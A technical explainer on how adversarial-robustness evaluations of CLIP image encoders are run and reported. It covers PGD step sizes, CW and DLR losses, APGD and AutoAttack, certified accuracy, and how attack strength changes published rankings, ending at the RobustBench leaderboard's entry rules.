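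A name such as PGD-20 includes only the number of steps, but the step size also matters. *Language-Driven Anchors for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2023), which trains image encoders to match text embeddings of class names, tests with 20 steps of 2/255. These steps total 40/255, enough to cross a budget of 4/255 several times. Twenty steps of 0.1/255 could never reach the edge of that budget. Croce and Hein found that the loss levels off after a few iterations unless the steps are extremely small, and that such small steps don't give better results. They therefore consider the number of iterations a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

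PGD can start from the original image or from a random point in the budget. *ATAC* (2025), a test-time defense for CLIP, describes a random start that draws the change to each value uniformly from −ε to ε. The formula in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* draws it from 0 to ε, so code that followed it literally would begin every search from a brightened image. An evaluator can also restart the search from several random points and count the image as robust only if every run fails. Restarts help when the loss has several peaks, because a single run may climb the wrong one.

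### When the step size equals ε

Several CLIP papers set PGD's step size equal to the budget. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* tests with PGD-100 at ε = 1/255 and a step size of 1/255. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) also runs PGD-100 with a fixed step size of 1/255, which equals the budget when ε = 1/255.

PGD can miss an adversarial example if its step size is too large. Suppose the attacker can change only one pixel value, the loss peaks at a change of 0.45ε, and the model misclassifies the image only if the change is between 0.3ε and 0.6ε. Starting from 0, PGD with a step size of ε moves to ε. The gradient there points back toward 0, so PGD alternates between 0 and ε no matter how many steps it takes. With a step size of ε/4, it moves to 0.25ε and then to 0.5ε, where the model misclassifies the image.

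A random start helps only at first. Once the change to a pixel value reaches the edge of the budget, steps of size ε can only move it between −ε, 0 and ε, just as they would if the attack had started from the original image. The attack can still fool many images, but it can't make fine adjustments, and running 100 steps instead of 20 doesn't help.

How much a step size of α = ε weakens the attack depends on how strongly the loss curves within the budget. If the loss is nearly linear, the best perturbation changes every value by the full ε, and large steps reach it quickly. The loss is more likely to be nearly linear at 1/255 than at 4/255, so α = ε may do little harm in some of these papers. Croce and Hein compared fixed step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, using PGD with momentum, which carries part of each move into the next. A step size of ε/4 most often gave the lowest robust accuracy, although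 2ε worked best on some models with unreliable gradients. FARE's published training settings also use ε/4, with ten steps of 1/255 at a budget of 4/255. An evaluator who has used α = ε can run PGD again with α = ε/4 and count an image as robust only if it survives both runs.

### The Carlini-Wagner margin loss

Cross-entropy can rise without bringing the image closer to a mistake, for example when probability moves from the correct class to many wrong classes at once. The Carlini-Wagner (CW) loss measures the margin between the correct class and its strongest rival:

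$$\text{CW} = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y .$$

The CW loss is positive exactly when the model misclassifies the image. In the earlier toy example, the tabby cat has a similarity of 0.270 and the lynx 0.250, so the loss is −0.020. After the strong attack, the loss is 0.262 − 0.255 = 0.007, and the prediction has changed.

Carlini and Wagner's original attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a mistake. In robustness papers, "CW" can also mean PGD with the CW loss in place of cross-entropy. *Language-Driven Anchors for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* uses "CW" for this version of PGD, with 30 steps of size 0.8/255. A result labeled "CW" is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the search method, step size and number of steps.

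### APGD

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD (APGD) so that the user doesn't have to choose a step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole budget, and reduces them when progress stalls. Each iteration first computes an ordinary PGD step, $z^{(k+1)}$, and then adds momentum:

$$x^{(k+1)} = P\Big(x^{(k)} + 0.75\,\big(z^{(k+1)} - x^{(k)}\big) + 0.25\,\big(x^{(k)} - x^{(k-1)}\big)\Big).$$

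At set checkpoints, APGD halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- APGD did not halve the step size at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, APGD resumes from the best image found so far. In a run of 100 iterations, the formula puts the checkpoints at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If APGD halves the step size every time, its last steps have size ε/64. The early steps explore the budget, and the late ones make fine adjustments that PGD can't make when α = ε.

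With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of six PGD variants on 32 of the 43 models Croce and Hein tested. Most of the exceptions were models with gradient masking, which makes gradients useless to an attack even though adversarial images still exist.

The confidence-weighting paper lists a step size equal to ε for both PGD and AutoAttack. Standard AutoAttack has no step-size setting because APGD adjusts the step size automatically, so readers can't tell from this description whether the evaluation used the standard version.

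### The DLR loss and its targeted version

Croce and Hein also introduced the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss. "Logits" is another word for class scores before the softmax, the formula that turns them into probabilities. If $z_{\pi_1} \ge z_{\pi_2} \ge z_{\pi_3} \ge \dots$ are the scores in descending order, then

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}} .$$

The DLR loss is the negative of the margin between the correct class and its strongest rival, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class has a similarity of 0.270 and the next two classes have 0.250 and 0.180, the loss is −0.020/0.090, or about −0.22. Like the CW loss, it is positive only when the model is wrong.

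The targeted version pushes the image toward one particular wrong class, $t$:

$$\text{DLR}_t = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4}\big)} .$$

If the toy example had a fourth class, "teapot", with a similarity of 0.160, the denominator would be 0.270 − 0.170 = 0.100. The loss would then be −0.2 with the lynx as the target and −0.9 with the school bus.

An untargeted attack moves the image toward whichever wrong class scores highest at each step, and it can get stuck near a class it never reaches. A targeted attack runs once for each of several wrong classes and succeeds if any run does. By default, AutoAttack targets the nine wrong classes, out of ImageNet's 999, that score highest on the original image. For a picture of a dog, many of these nine are likely to be similar breeds.

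Targeted attacks take longer than untargeted ones. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) timed both on a TinyImageNet classifier. Untargeted APGD with the DLR loss took 647 seconds, and the targeted version took 3,294. They also propose a faster alternative to the targeted attack, an untargeted attack that initializes the search with cross-entropy and then switches to DLR. An improved version briefly pushes the image away from the tenth-ranked class before the switch. It took 648 seconds and came within 0.12 points of the targeted attack's robust accuracy. The comparison used supervised classifiers, so it doesn't show how well the attack works on CLIP.

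### CLIP's factor of 100

CLIP's temperature factor of about 100, which *ATAC* writes as division by 0.01, leaves the ranking of the classes unchanged. It does change the cross-entropy gradient, which is

$$\nabla_x \text{CE} = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i - (1 - p_y)\nabla_x z_y .$$

The probabilities determine how strongly each class influences the direction of the attack. For the original image in the three-class toy example, they depend on the factor as follows:

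| Factor | Tabby cat | Lynx | School bus | CW loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.6% | 33.9% | 31.6% | −0.02 | −0.22 |
| 100 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 0.01% | −2 | −0.22 |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 0.0000002% | 0% | −20 | −0.22 |

If the factor is too large, the gradient vanishes. At a factor of 1,000, the probability of "tabby cat" differs from 1 by about two parts in a billion, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. An ℓ∞ attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so it can still work when the gradient is very small, but a gradient of exactly zero doesn't move the pixel.

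Croce and Hein showed this on a CIFAR-10 model, which classifies small images into ten classes. With the model's original scores, almost every gradient entry was zero, and 100 steps of PGD achieved little. Dividing the scores by a constant made the attack much more effective without changing any predictions.

Without the factor, cross-entropy has a different weakness. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so with 1,000 classes no softmax probability can exceed 0.74%. All the wrong classes then get nearly equal weight. The attack lowers the image's similarity to the correct class, but it raises the similarity to "school bus" almost as much as to "lynx", even though "lynx" is much easier to reach.

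The DLR loss is the same in every row of the table because the factor cancels out of the fraction. The CW loss grows with the factor, but its gradient keeps the same sign, so ordinary rescaling doesn't affect ℓ∞ steps. Croce and Hein note that an extreme factor could still cause gradient masking under CW.

CLIP papers differ in whether their formulas scale the scores by a temperature. The confidence-weighting paper includes one in its cross-entropy formula, while Schlarmann and colleagues and *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* do not. The code may differ from the formula, since authors often leave out constants. AutoAttack uses the scores as the model returns them, so the result depends on how the evaluator has wrapped CLIP as a classifier.

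Printing the scores for a few images shows whether they include the factor. Scores between −1 and 1 are plain cosines, while scores in the tens already include it. The check matters most when a paper relies on PGD with cross-entropy alone. Schlarmann and colleagues also attacked with targeted DLR, so the factor doesn't affect that part of their evaluation.

Scaling can also make a training method look more robust than it is. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) reports that training with a high temperature greatly increases robustness to gradient-based untargeted attacks. Training divides the scores by the temperature, so a high temperature encourages the network to produce larger scores. If an attack omits this division, its cross-entropy gradient may vanish. Testing with targeted DLR and a gradient-free attack would show whether the gain is real.

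### AutoAttack's four attacks

AutoAttack combines two versions of APGD with two attacks that search differently. The defaults below are those of the standard version.

| Attack | What it looks for | What it uses | Default effort per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | The highest cross-entropy within the budget | Gradients | 1 run of 100 iterations |
| APGD-T | The highest targeted DLR loss within the budget | Gradients | 9 target classes, 100 iterations each |
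| FAB-T | The smallest change that reaches a target class | Gradients | 9 target classes, 100 iterations each |
| Square | A mistake found by random search | Class scores only | 5,000 queries |

An image that survives all four goes through 1,900 iterations of gradient-based attack and 5,000 queries. PGD-20 without restarts uses 20 iterations.

FAB (fast adaptive boundary) looks for the nearest point where the prediction changes. At each iteration it treats the boundary between the correct class and the target as flat and estimates how far away it is. If the gap between the two scores is $m$ and the gradient of that gap is $g$, the estimated ℓ∞ distance is

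$$\frac{m}{\|g\|_1} .$$

With a gap of 0.020 and $\|g\|_1 = 10$, the estimate is 0.002, about half of an 8-bit step. FAB moves toward the estimated boundary while staying close to the original image, then repeats the estimate from the new point. The attack succeeds if the smallest change it finds is within ε. The untargeted version needs the gradients of all the class scores at every iteration, which takes too much computation with 1,000 classes, so AutoAttack uses the targeted version.

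Square needs no gradients. It picks a random square in the image, changes the values inside it within the budget, and queries the model for its new scores. Square keeps the change if it brings the model closer to a mistake and discards it otherwise. The squares become smaller as the search goes on.

Gradient masking can't stop this search directly, so Square is a useful check when gradients are unreliable. *CLIPure* (2025), a test-time defense that cleans CLIP's image embeddings, includes a Square evaluation at 8/255 to get around its code's limit on gradient-based attacks. But Square is a weak test by itself. On a supervised ImageNet model at 4/255, Croce and Hein measured 46.8% robust accuracy under Square alone and 27.6% under all four attacks.

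### The per-image worst case

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly after every attack. Suppose a model classifies five clean images correctly, and the four attacks give these results:

| Image | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fooled | correct | correct | correct | fooled |
| 2 | fooled | fooled | correct | correct | fooled |
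| 3 | correct | fooled | fooled | correct | fooled |
| 4 | correct | correct | correct | fooled | fooled |
| 5 | correct | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| Robust accuracy | 60% | 60% | 80% | 80% | 20% |

The model still classifies three or four of the five images correctly under each attack alone, but only image 5 under all four. The correct accuracy is therefore 20%, far below both the lowest of the four single-attack accuracies (60%) and their average (70%).

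Calculating the combined figure requires a record of which images each attack fooled. If a paper reports 60% accuracy under PGD and 60% under CW without that record, the accuracy under both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, assuming perfect clean accuracy. The headline figure in *Finetune Like You Pretrain* is an average over three attacks, so it can't be converted into a worst-case figure either.

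Real attacks overlap much more than those in the example. On the ImageNet model above, APGD-T alone left 27.7% accuracy, and the other three attacks lowered it by only 0.1 points. But on a CIFAR-10 defense that Croce and Hein also tested, FAB-T left the clean accuracy of 79.3% unchanged, while APGD-T left 32.3%, Square 20.4% and all four together 18.5%.

The code first removes the images that the model misclassifies without an attack, then runs each attack only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after all earlier attacks. This saves time without changing the worst-case rule.

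### Shortened versions of AutoAttack

Schlarmann and colleagues evaluated TeCoA and FARE with only the first two attacks, APGD-CE and APGD with the targeted DLR loss, at 100 iterations each. They omitted FAB, which searches for the smallest change, and Square, which searches without gradients. Their evaluation is still stronger than the two-attack evaluation in the original TeCoA paper, which used the untargeted DLR loss.

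Leaving out FAB and Square probably matters little for these adversarially fine-tuned encoders, if they behave like the supervised ImageNet model above. It is riskier for a defense that makes gradients unreliable. Without Square, the CIFAR-10 defense would look much more robust, since its accuracy under both APGD attacks is well above 18.5%. Even the full set of attacks isn't tailored to any particular defense, so some test-time defenses should also be tested with an adaptive attack.

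*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* uses the name AutoAttack for the "rand" version, which combines APGD-CE with untargeted APGD-DLR. Croce and Hein intended this version for models whose predictions vary randomly. It averages 20 gradients at each step to smooth out the randomness, and it leaves out FAB because FAB's images lie so close to the decision boundary that slight randomness can undo the attack. For a model without randomness, the 20 gradients are identical, so averaging them adds computation without strengthening the attack. The evaluation also omits targeted DLR, which was the strongest single attack on most of Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models.

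AutoAttack, or a similar name, can refer to three different sets of attacks: the standard four, the two used in the FARE paper, and the two in the rand version. To compare results, readers need the list of attacks as well as the name.

### Certified accuracy

Randomized smoothing is a certified method, so it gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, not the upper bound that an attack gives. It adds random noise to the image many times and takes a vote. For a base classifier $f$, the smoothed classifier is

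$$g(x) = \arg\max_k \; \Pr\big[f(x + \eta) = k\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Here $\eta$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel value. If the winning class gets a share of at least $p_A > 1/2$, then no change with an ℓ2 norm below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can alter the vote, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and $p_A$ = 90%, the certified radius $R$ is 0.64. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that $g$ classifies correctly and for which the proof reaches at least that radius.

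An evaluator can't compute $p_A$ exactly and has to estimate it from samples, so the proof holds only with high probability. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the evaluator can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that $p_A$ is at least 99.993%, which caps the radius at about 3.8σ.

Smoothing gives an ℓ2 guarantee because Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction. For a 224×224 image, covering an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.5, and covering 4/255 requires 6.1. With 100,000 samples, a radius of 6.1 needs noise with σ of at least 1.6, while pixel values run only from 0 to 1. Noise that strong hides most of the picture, so smoothing can't give a useful certificate at 4/255.

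Certified and attacked accuracy should not share a column, because certified accuracy can only underestimate true robust accuracy and attacked accuracy can only overestimate it. Suppose model A has 40% certified accuracy and model B has 45% accuracy under attack, with the same norm and budget. A's true robust accuracy could be 50% and B's 42%, in which case the column would rank them in the wrong order. The comparison shows which model is more robust only when the certified figure is higher, as it would be if A had 50% certified accuracy.

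Certificates and attacks also usually use different norms, and a certificate applies to the smoothed classifier $g$, not to the network $f$ that an attack normally tests. A table that includes both certified and attack results needs separate columns, with the norm, radius and classifier stated for each.

An attack's upper bound and a verified lower bound on robust accuracy are most informative when both apply to the same model under the same budget. Croce and Hein give such a pair for a classifier of handwritten digits at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Its developers trained it for provable robustness, and its verified lower bound, obtained without smoothing, is 93.32%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy lies between these two figures, a range of 0.64 points.

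## How attack strength changes the reported number

The choice of attack can change a model's measured robust accuracy by more than most new defenses do. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* tests undefended CLIP ViT-B/32 on 16 datasets at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255. Average accuracy is 17.38% under 10-step PGD and 1.74% under standard AutoAttack. On ImageNet, it is 6.09% under PGD and 0.00% under AutoAttack. The model and budget are the same in both tests, so the gap comes from adversarial images that AutoAttack found and PGD missed.

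### Undefended CLIP as a control

Undefended CLIP is a useful control because perturbations well below 1/255 are usually enough to make it misclassify an image, so its true robust accuracy at 1/255 is close to zero. If an evaluation measures a much higher accuracy at that budget, the attack has failed on images where a better attack would have succeeded.

Several other papers include this control for the same encoder and budget. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2024) introduced TGA-ZSR in *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models*. This fine-tuning method keeps CLIP matching the text to the same image regions under attack. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* introduced UCAT, which aligns the model's predictions and confidence on attacked images with those on clean ones. Schlarmann and colleagues tested ViT-B/32 alongside their larger models.

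| Source | Attack | ImageNet | Average over datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMG-AFT paper | PGD, 10 steps | 6.09 | 17.38 (16 datasets) |
| PMG-AFT paper | AutoAttack, standard | 0.00 | 1.74 (16) |
| Yu and colleagues | PGD, 100 steps | 1.24 | 4.90 (16) |
| Yu and colleagues | AutoAttack, standard | 0.04 | 0.09 (16) |
| UCAT paper | PGD, 100 steps | 0.48 | 3.46 (16) |
| UCAT paper | CW, 100 steps | 1.10 | 4.06 (16) |
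| UCAT paper | AutoAttack, "rand" version | 0.04 | 0.51 (16) |
| Schlarmann and colleagues | Two APGD attacks | 0.0 | 0.3 (without ImageNet) |

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* also lists 0.09% under AutoAttack, across 15 datasets that do not include ImageNet. That figure and the other baselines come from Yu and colleagues, so it is not an independent confirmation.

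Attack strength doesn't explain every difference in the table. The PMG-AFT paper and Yu and colleagues both used standard AutoAttack, yet undefended CLIP's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 is 8.98% in the first and 0.01% in the second. Its clean accuracy on Caltech101, a set of object photographs, also differs, at 32.42% in one paper and 85.34% in the other. Something else in the two evaluations must differ, perhaps the class names or the preprocessing. It is therefore safer to compare two attacks within one paper than to compare 17.38% from one paper with 0.09% from another.

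The control also varies by dataset. In the UCAT paper, 100-step PGD leaves undefended CLIP with 0.48% accuracy on ImageNet but 23.64% on STL-10, which has only ten classes. ImageNet has so many similar classes that even a mediocre attack usually causes an error. If undefended CLIP keeps several percent accuracy, that is therefore a stronger sign that the attack is too weak on ImageNet than on STL-10.

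### What a nonzero control reveals

In the PMG-AFT paper, undefended CLIP has an average accuracy of 59.98% on clean images and 17.38% under 10-step PGD. If its true robust accuracy is near zero, the attack failed on about 29% of the images that the model had classified correctly (17.38/59.98).

One likely cause is that the attack used too few steps. The paper's formula for PGD also adds the gradient itself to the image, whereas the usual ℓ∞ attack adds only its sign. Code that followed this formula literally would probably take very small steps, although the formula may be a simplification. Yu et al. and the UCAT paper both used 100 steps, but with a step size equal to the budget, which prevents fine adjustments.

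The same attack also produces the defended models' scores in the table. Some images count as robust for those models only because the search failed, so these scores are too high as well. Subtracting the control from every score would not correct this, because an attack can fail more often on one model than on another. In the UCAT paper's tests at 1/255, the control is 3.46% under PGD, but replacing PGD with AutoAttack lowers TeCoA's score by 1.12 points and PMG-AFT's by 13.75.

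Testing an attack on an undefended model as a control proves that the attack is weak if accuracy stays high, but even zero accuracy doesn't show that the attack is strong enough for defended models. The UCAT paper also tests at 2/255, using models trained at that budget. There, 100-step PGD reduces undefended CLIP's accuracy to 0.00%, but switching from PGD to AutoAttack still lowers TGA-ZSR from 20.02% to 12.30% and PMG-AFT from 11.86% to 2.06%.

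This check can also show that an attack is weaker than its reputation. At 2/255, the UCAT paper adds two attack suites, CAA and A³, which it describes as strong and adaptive. Undefended CLIP keeps 5.32% accuracy under CAA and 5.58% under A³, although plain PGD had already reduced it to 0.00%. As run in that paper, neither suite is a harder test than AutoAttack.

The control row can also contain copying errors. The UCAT paper's encoder comparison lists undefended ViT-B/32 at 5.58% accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255, but its main results list 0.51%. The 16 individual values behind the 5.58% exactly match those of the A³ test at 2/255, so the row was probably copied from there. The error reduces UCAT's apparent gain over the original model from 30.07 points to 25.00.

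### From PGD to AutoAttack on defended models

Adversarially fine-tuned models usually lose a smaller share of their accuracy than undefended CLIP does when AutoAttack replaces PGD. The values below are averages over 16 datasets at 1/255.

| Source and model | PGD | AutoAttack | Loss in points | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMG-AFT paper: undefended CLIP | 17.38 | 1.74 | 15.6 | 90% |
| PMG-AFT paper: TeCoA | 26.96 | 10.33 | 16.6 | 62% |
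| PMG-AFT paper: PMG-AFT | 31.95 | 17.91 | 14.0 | 44% |
| Yu and colleagues: undefended CLIP | 4.90 | 0.09 | 4.8 | 98% |
| Yu and colleagues: TeCoA | 28.06 | 26.55 | 1.5 | 5% |
| Yu and colleagues: PMG-AFT | 32.51 | 30.78 | 1.7 | 5% |

In the PMG-AFT paper, TeCoA loses a smaller share of its robust accuracy under the stronger attack than undefended CLIP does, but slightly more percentage points, since CLIP started lower. In the results of Yu and colleagues, who used ten times as many PGD steps, the fine-tuned models lose less than CLIP by both measures. The confidence-weighting paper reports a similarly small drop for its own method, CAW, from 34.91% to 33.51% over 15 datasets.

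Adversarial fine-tuning can make the drop in accuracy under a stronger attack small for two reasons. It tends to make the loss smoother within the budget, so plain PGD already gets close to the maximum and a better search adds little. It also leaves some images so far from any decision boundary that no change within the budget can fool the model. Undefended CLIP has almost no such images, so when it still classifies an image correctly under PGD, the attack has nearly always missed an adversarial example that exists within the budget.

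An attack that is too weak for evaluation can still be strong enough for training. CAW and UCAT both train with 2-step PGD, yet they lose only 1.4 and 1.6 points of robust accuracy when AutoAttack replaces 100-step PGD in evaluation.

Both papers ran standard AutoAttack at 1/255 on a model called TeCoA, but one reports an average of 10.33% and the other 26.55%. The number of PGD steps therefore can't explain all of the difference between their results. The models or other parts of the evaluation must differ as well.

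In Yu and colleagues' tests, FARE scores higher under AutoAttack (19.78%) than under PGD (18.25%), and on TinyImageNet alone the gain is almost five points. A gain this large is hard to explain if both attacks ran correctly on the same model, although PGD can occasionally succeed on an image where AutoAttack fails. It is more likely that the two runs used different checkpoints or settings.

### The ranking of methods

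Weak attacks would still rank methods correctly if every model lost the same amount of accuracy under a stronger attack. The UCAT paper is the best available test of this because it runs three attacks on the same seven models, including Comp-TGA, a later extension of TGA-ZSR. All the defended models were fine-tuned on TinyImageNet at 1/255. The values below are ImageNet accuracies in percent, with attacks also at 1/255.

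| Model | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | CW, 100 steps | AutoAttack, "rand" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 59.15 | 0.48 | 1.10 | 0.04 |
| TeCoA | 32.89 | 18.47 | 17.70 | 17.19 |
| FARE | 42.93 | 5.20 | 5.34 | 0.86 |
| PMG-AFT | 46.74 | 18.09 | 11.72 | 7.90 |
| TGA-ZSR | 39.27 | 20.39 | 20.01 | 19.12 |
| Comp-TGA | 42.23 | 20.07 | 19.94 | 15.87 |
| UCAT | 43.20 | 22.22 | 21.14 | 20.15 |

UCAT ranks first under all three attacks, but the order of the other models changes with the attack. Comp-TGA beats TeCoA by 1.6 points under PGD but trails it by 1.3 points under AutoAttack. PMG-AFT is almost level with TeCoA under PGD but 9.3 points behind it under AutoAttack. Averaged over all 16 datasets, PMG-AFT drops from second among the six defended models under PGD (31.63%) to fifth under AutoAttack (17.88%).

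Much of PMG-AFT's drop appears when CW replaces PGD, even without AutoAttack. This suggests that PGD's cross-entropy loss gives poorer directions for attacking this model than CW's margin loss does. The reason may be how PMG-AFT's training changes the class scores, but the UCAT paper doesn't isolate the cause. An evaluator could have found the problem by comparing the two losses, without running AutoAttack.

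The PMG-AFT paper does not find the reversal reported in the UCAT paper. In its tests, PMG-AFT's average lead over TeCoA grows from 5.0 points under PGD to 7.6 under AutoAttack. Yu and colleagues measured a lead of about 4 points under both attacks. The UCAT paper's result therefore holds for the PMG-AFT model it tested, but may not hold for other versions of the method.

Yu and colleagues report that TGA-ZSR beats PMG-AFT by 9.58 points under PGD (42.09% against 32.51%) but by only 0.08 under AutoAttack (30.86% against 30.78%), and they acknowledge that the improvement under AutoAttack is limited. However, the two TGA-ZSR scores seem to come from different models, so the stronger attack may not be the only reason the lead shrinks. β weights a loss term that keeps the new model's behavior on clean images close to the original's. Yu and colleagues set it to 0.05 for the main experiments and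 for CW, and to 0.009 for AutoAttack. Since β acts only during training, changing it means training another model.

In their ablation study, the method scores 31.71% under 100-step PGD without this loss term and 31.58% with β = 0.03. A model with β = 0.009 would therefore probably score a little under 32% under PGD, only about one point above its 30.86% under AutoAttack. The model that scored 42.09% under PGD has no published AutoAttack result in that paper. It could be much more robust than the other model, or PGD could be failing on it, and there isn't enough data in the reported results to tell which.

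The choice of attack also affects comparisons with later methods. The confidence-weighting paper includes TGA-ZSR in its AutoAttack comparison, where CAW scores 33.51% and TGA-ZSR 31.63%, but omits it from the PGD comparison. Yu and colleagues' published PGD results for TGA-ZSR average about 43% over the same 15 datasets, compared with 34.91% for CAW. The order of the two methods therefore depends on the attack, though "TGA-ZSR" seems to refer to a different model in each case.

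The gaps between methods also depend on the attack in the UCAT paper's second set of models, which were trained and tested at 2/255. TGA-ZSR trails TeCoA by 0.7 points on average under PGD and by 7.2 under AutoAttack. A PGD lead of a point or two is weak evidence that one method is more robust than another, because the drop from PGD to AutoAttack differs between methods by far more than that.

### Weak attacks that favor the undefended model

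Under a weak attack, undefended CLIP can even score higher than a model that training has made more robust. In the PMG-AFT paper, undefended CLIP scores 42.18% on CIFAR-10 under 10-step PGD, while TeCoA scores 40.82%. Under AutoAttack, TeCoA leads with 9.96% to CLIP's 8.98%. On ImageNet, undefended CLIP scores 6.09% under PGD, above the 5.56% of a TeCoA variant that trains only added prompts, but it falls to 0.00% under AutoAttack.

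CAA overstates robustness more in the UCAT paper. At 2/255 on Food101, a dataset of food photographs, undefended CLIP has a robust accuracy of 9.80% under CAA but 0.03% under AutoAttack. TeCoA has 6.49% under CAA and 5.54% under AutoAttack.

FGSM is even more prone to this mistake. On an adversarially trained model, whose loss is smoother, its single step causes many of the errors that a full search would. On undefended CLIP, where the loss can curve sharply, the step can miss nearby images that fool the model. An FGSM test could therefore make undefended CLIP look more robust than an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier such as XCiT-L. Under stronger attacks, XCiT-L is clearly more robust, since it keeps 28.7% accuracy at 8/255 while CLIP with the larger ViT-L/14 encoder falls to 0.0% at 2/255.

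*Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) points out that when a test generates new images for each model, a difference in accuracy may only mean that one model's images were harder. White-box attacks have the same problem, since each model faces images made to fool it. A strong attack makes the comparison fairer by bringing every model close to its own worst case.

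Zhang and colleagues' own test has to confirm that an altered image still shows its original class. They use a majority vote of CLIP, an adversarially trained ConvNeXt and a third model, so that the result depends less on the robustness of any one of them. This precaution is sensible because small changes easily fool CLIP.

### The case for weak attacks

Weak attacks take much less time to run. Yu and colleagues tested with 100-step PGD on an RTX 3090 graphics card and report a test time of 21 seconds per batch of 256 images. If this includes the attack, as its length suggests, testing all 50,000 ImageNet validation images takes about 70 minutes.

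On the same hardware, AutoAttack with default settings would take roughly nine hours for a model that classifies 43% of the clean images correctly and 22% after the first of the four attacks, which is close to UCAT's results under PGD. This estimate assumes that three queries take as long as one gradient iteration. The two APGD attacks alone would take just under three hours. Undefended CLIP would need only about 40 minutes, because it would misclassify almost all images after the first attack. This control is therefore one of the quickest parts of a full evaluation, and there is little reason to leave it out.

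A researcher may train dozens of versions of a model during development, and a nine-hour evaluation of each is hard to justify. Any attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a weak attack is enough to reject a version that scores badly, but not to show that a version is good.

Choosing the version with the highest PGD score also creates a bias, because a version can score well either because it is robust or because PGD works badly on it. Yu and colleagues chose β on held-out TinyImageNet images, where robust accuracy was 64.01% at β = 0.05 and 47.25% at β = 0.04. Such a large jump from a small change in one training weight is a good reason to run a stronger attack before accepting the top-scoring version. A workable compromise is to screen with PGD, then run both APGD attacks on the best few versions and all four attacks on the final model.

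## The standard leaderboard for supervised ImageNet models

The RobustBench leaderboard partly resolves these discrepancies for supervised ImageNet classifiers. Its maintainers retest submitted models themselves. For the ImageNet ℓ∞ track, they run the standard version of AutoAttack on every model with a budget of 4/255, so a gap between two entries can't come from a weaker attack in one of the original papers.

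### How the ImageNet track works

The maintainers drew 5,000 of the 50,000 validation images at random and published their IDs, so every model is tested on the same images. Testing on all 50,000 would take too long. *RobustBench* reports that evaluating a ResNet-18, a small network, on the 5,000 images took 1.6 hours on one Tesla V100 graphics card, and larger or more robust models take longer. AutoAttack's random choices add very little error, much less than the choice of test images does. Over four random seeds, the ResNet-18's robust accuracy averaged 25.31%, with a standard deviation of 0.01 percentage points.

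Submitters choose their own resolution and cropping, which the maintainers treat as a design choice like the architecture. The 4/255 limit applies to the network's input values at every resolution. Submitters can therefore raise their score slightly by changing the preprocessing and leaving the weights alone. For example, Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem is ninth in the model list with 56.1%, and the 57.3% they measured at 256×256 pixels would lift it to eighth. Different versions of the image-processing libraries also changed the same model's clean accuracy by up to 0.16 points, or 8 of the 5,000 images, so the maintainers fixed which versions are used.

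*RobustBench* requires a public paper and the model's weights for a new entry, but authors can share the weights with the maintainers alone. Authors who have run AutoAttack themselves can get a temporary entry without sharing weights. The maintainers mark such entries as unverified and may remove them later.

### The three entry conditions

Some defenses make standard attacks fail without making the model much more robust. To keep them out, the maintainers accept only models that meet three conditions:

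- **Useful gradients.** The gradient with respect to the image must not be zero in general. If a model rounds its input to a few levels, for example, small changes usually have no effect on the output, so a gradient attack has no direction to follow. Gradient-free attacks are weaker. An evaluator can replace the rounding with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, but this has to be designed for each model.
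- **A deterministic forward pass.** The same image must always produce the same output. Randomness makes gradients noisy, and averaging them over many runs doesn't always restore the attack's strength. It also changes the meaning of robust accuracy, because a model may classify the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next.
- **No optimization loop inside the model.** Some defenses run an iterative search on each image before classifying it. Computing gradients through all those iterations is very difficult or extremely expensive, so evaluators usually need losses made by hand for the particular defense.

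These conditions can also exclude defenses that work. The maintainers concede that this may bias research away from such defenses, but they consider reliable scores more important than openness. They plan to relax the conditions if a reliable standard test becomes available, and they name defenses that adapt at test time as a candidate for such a change. Many of the test-time defenses for CLIP would fail the second or third condition.

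### Corrections from outside attacks

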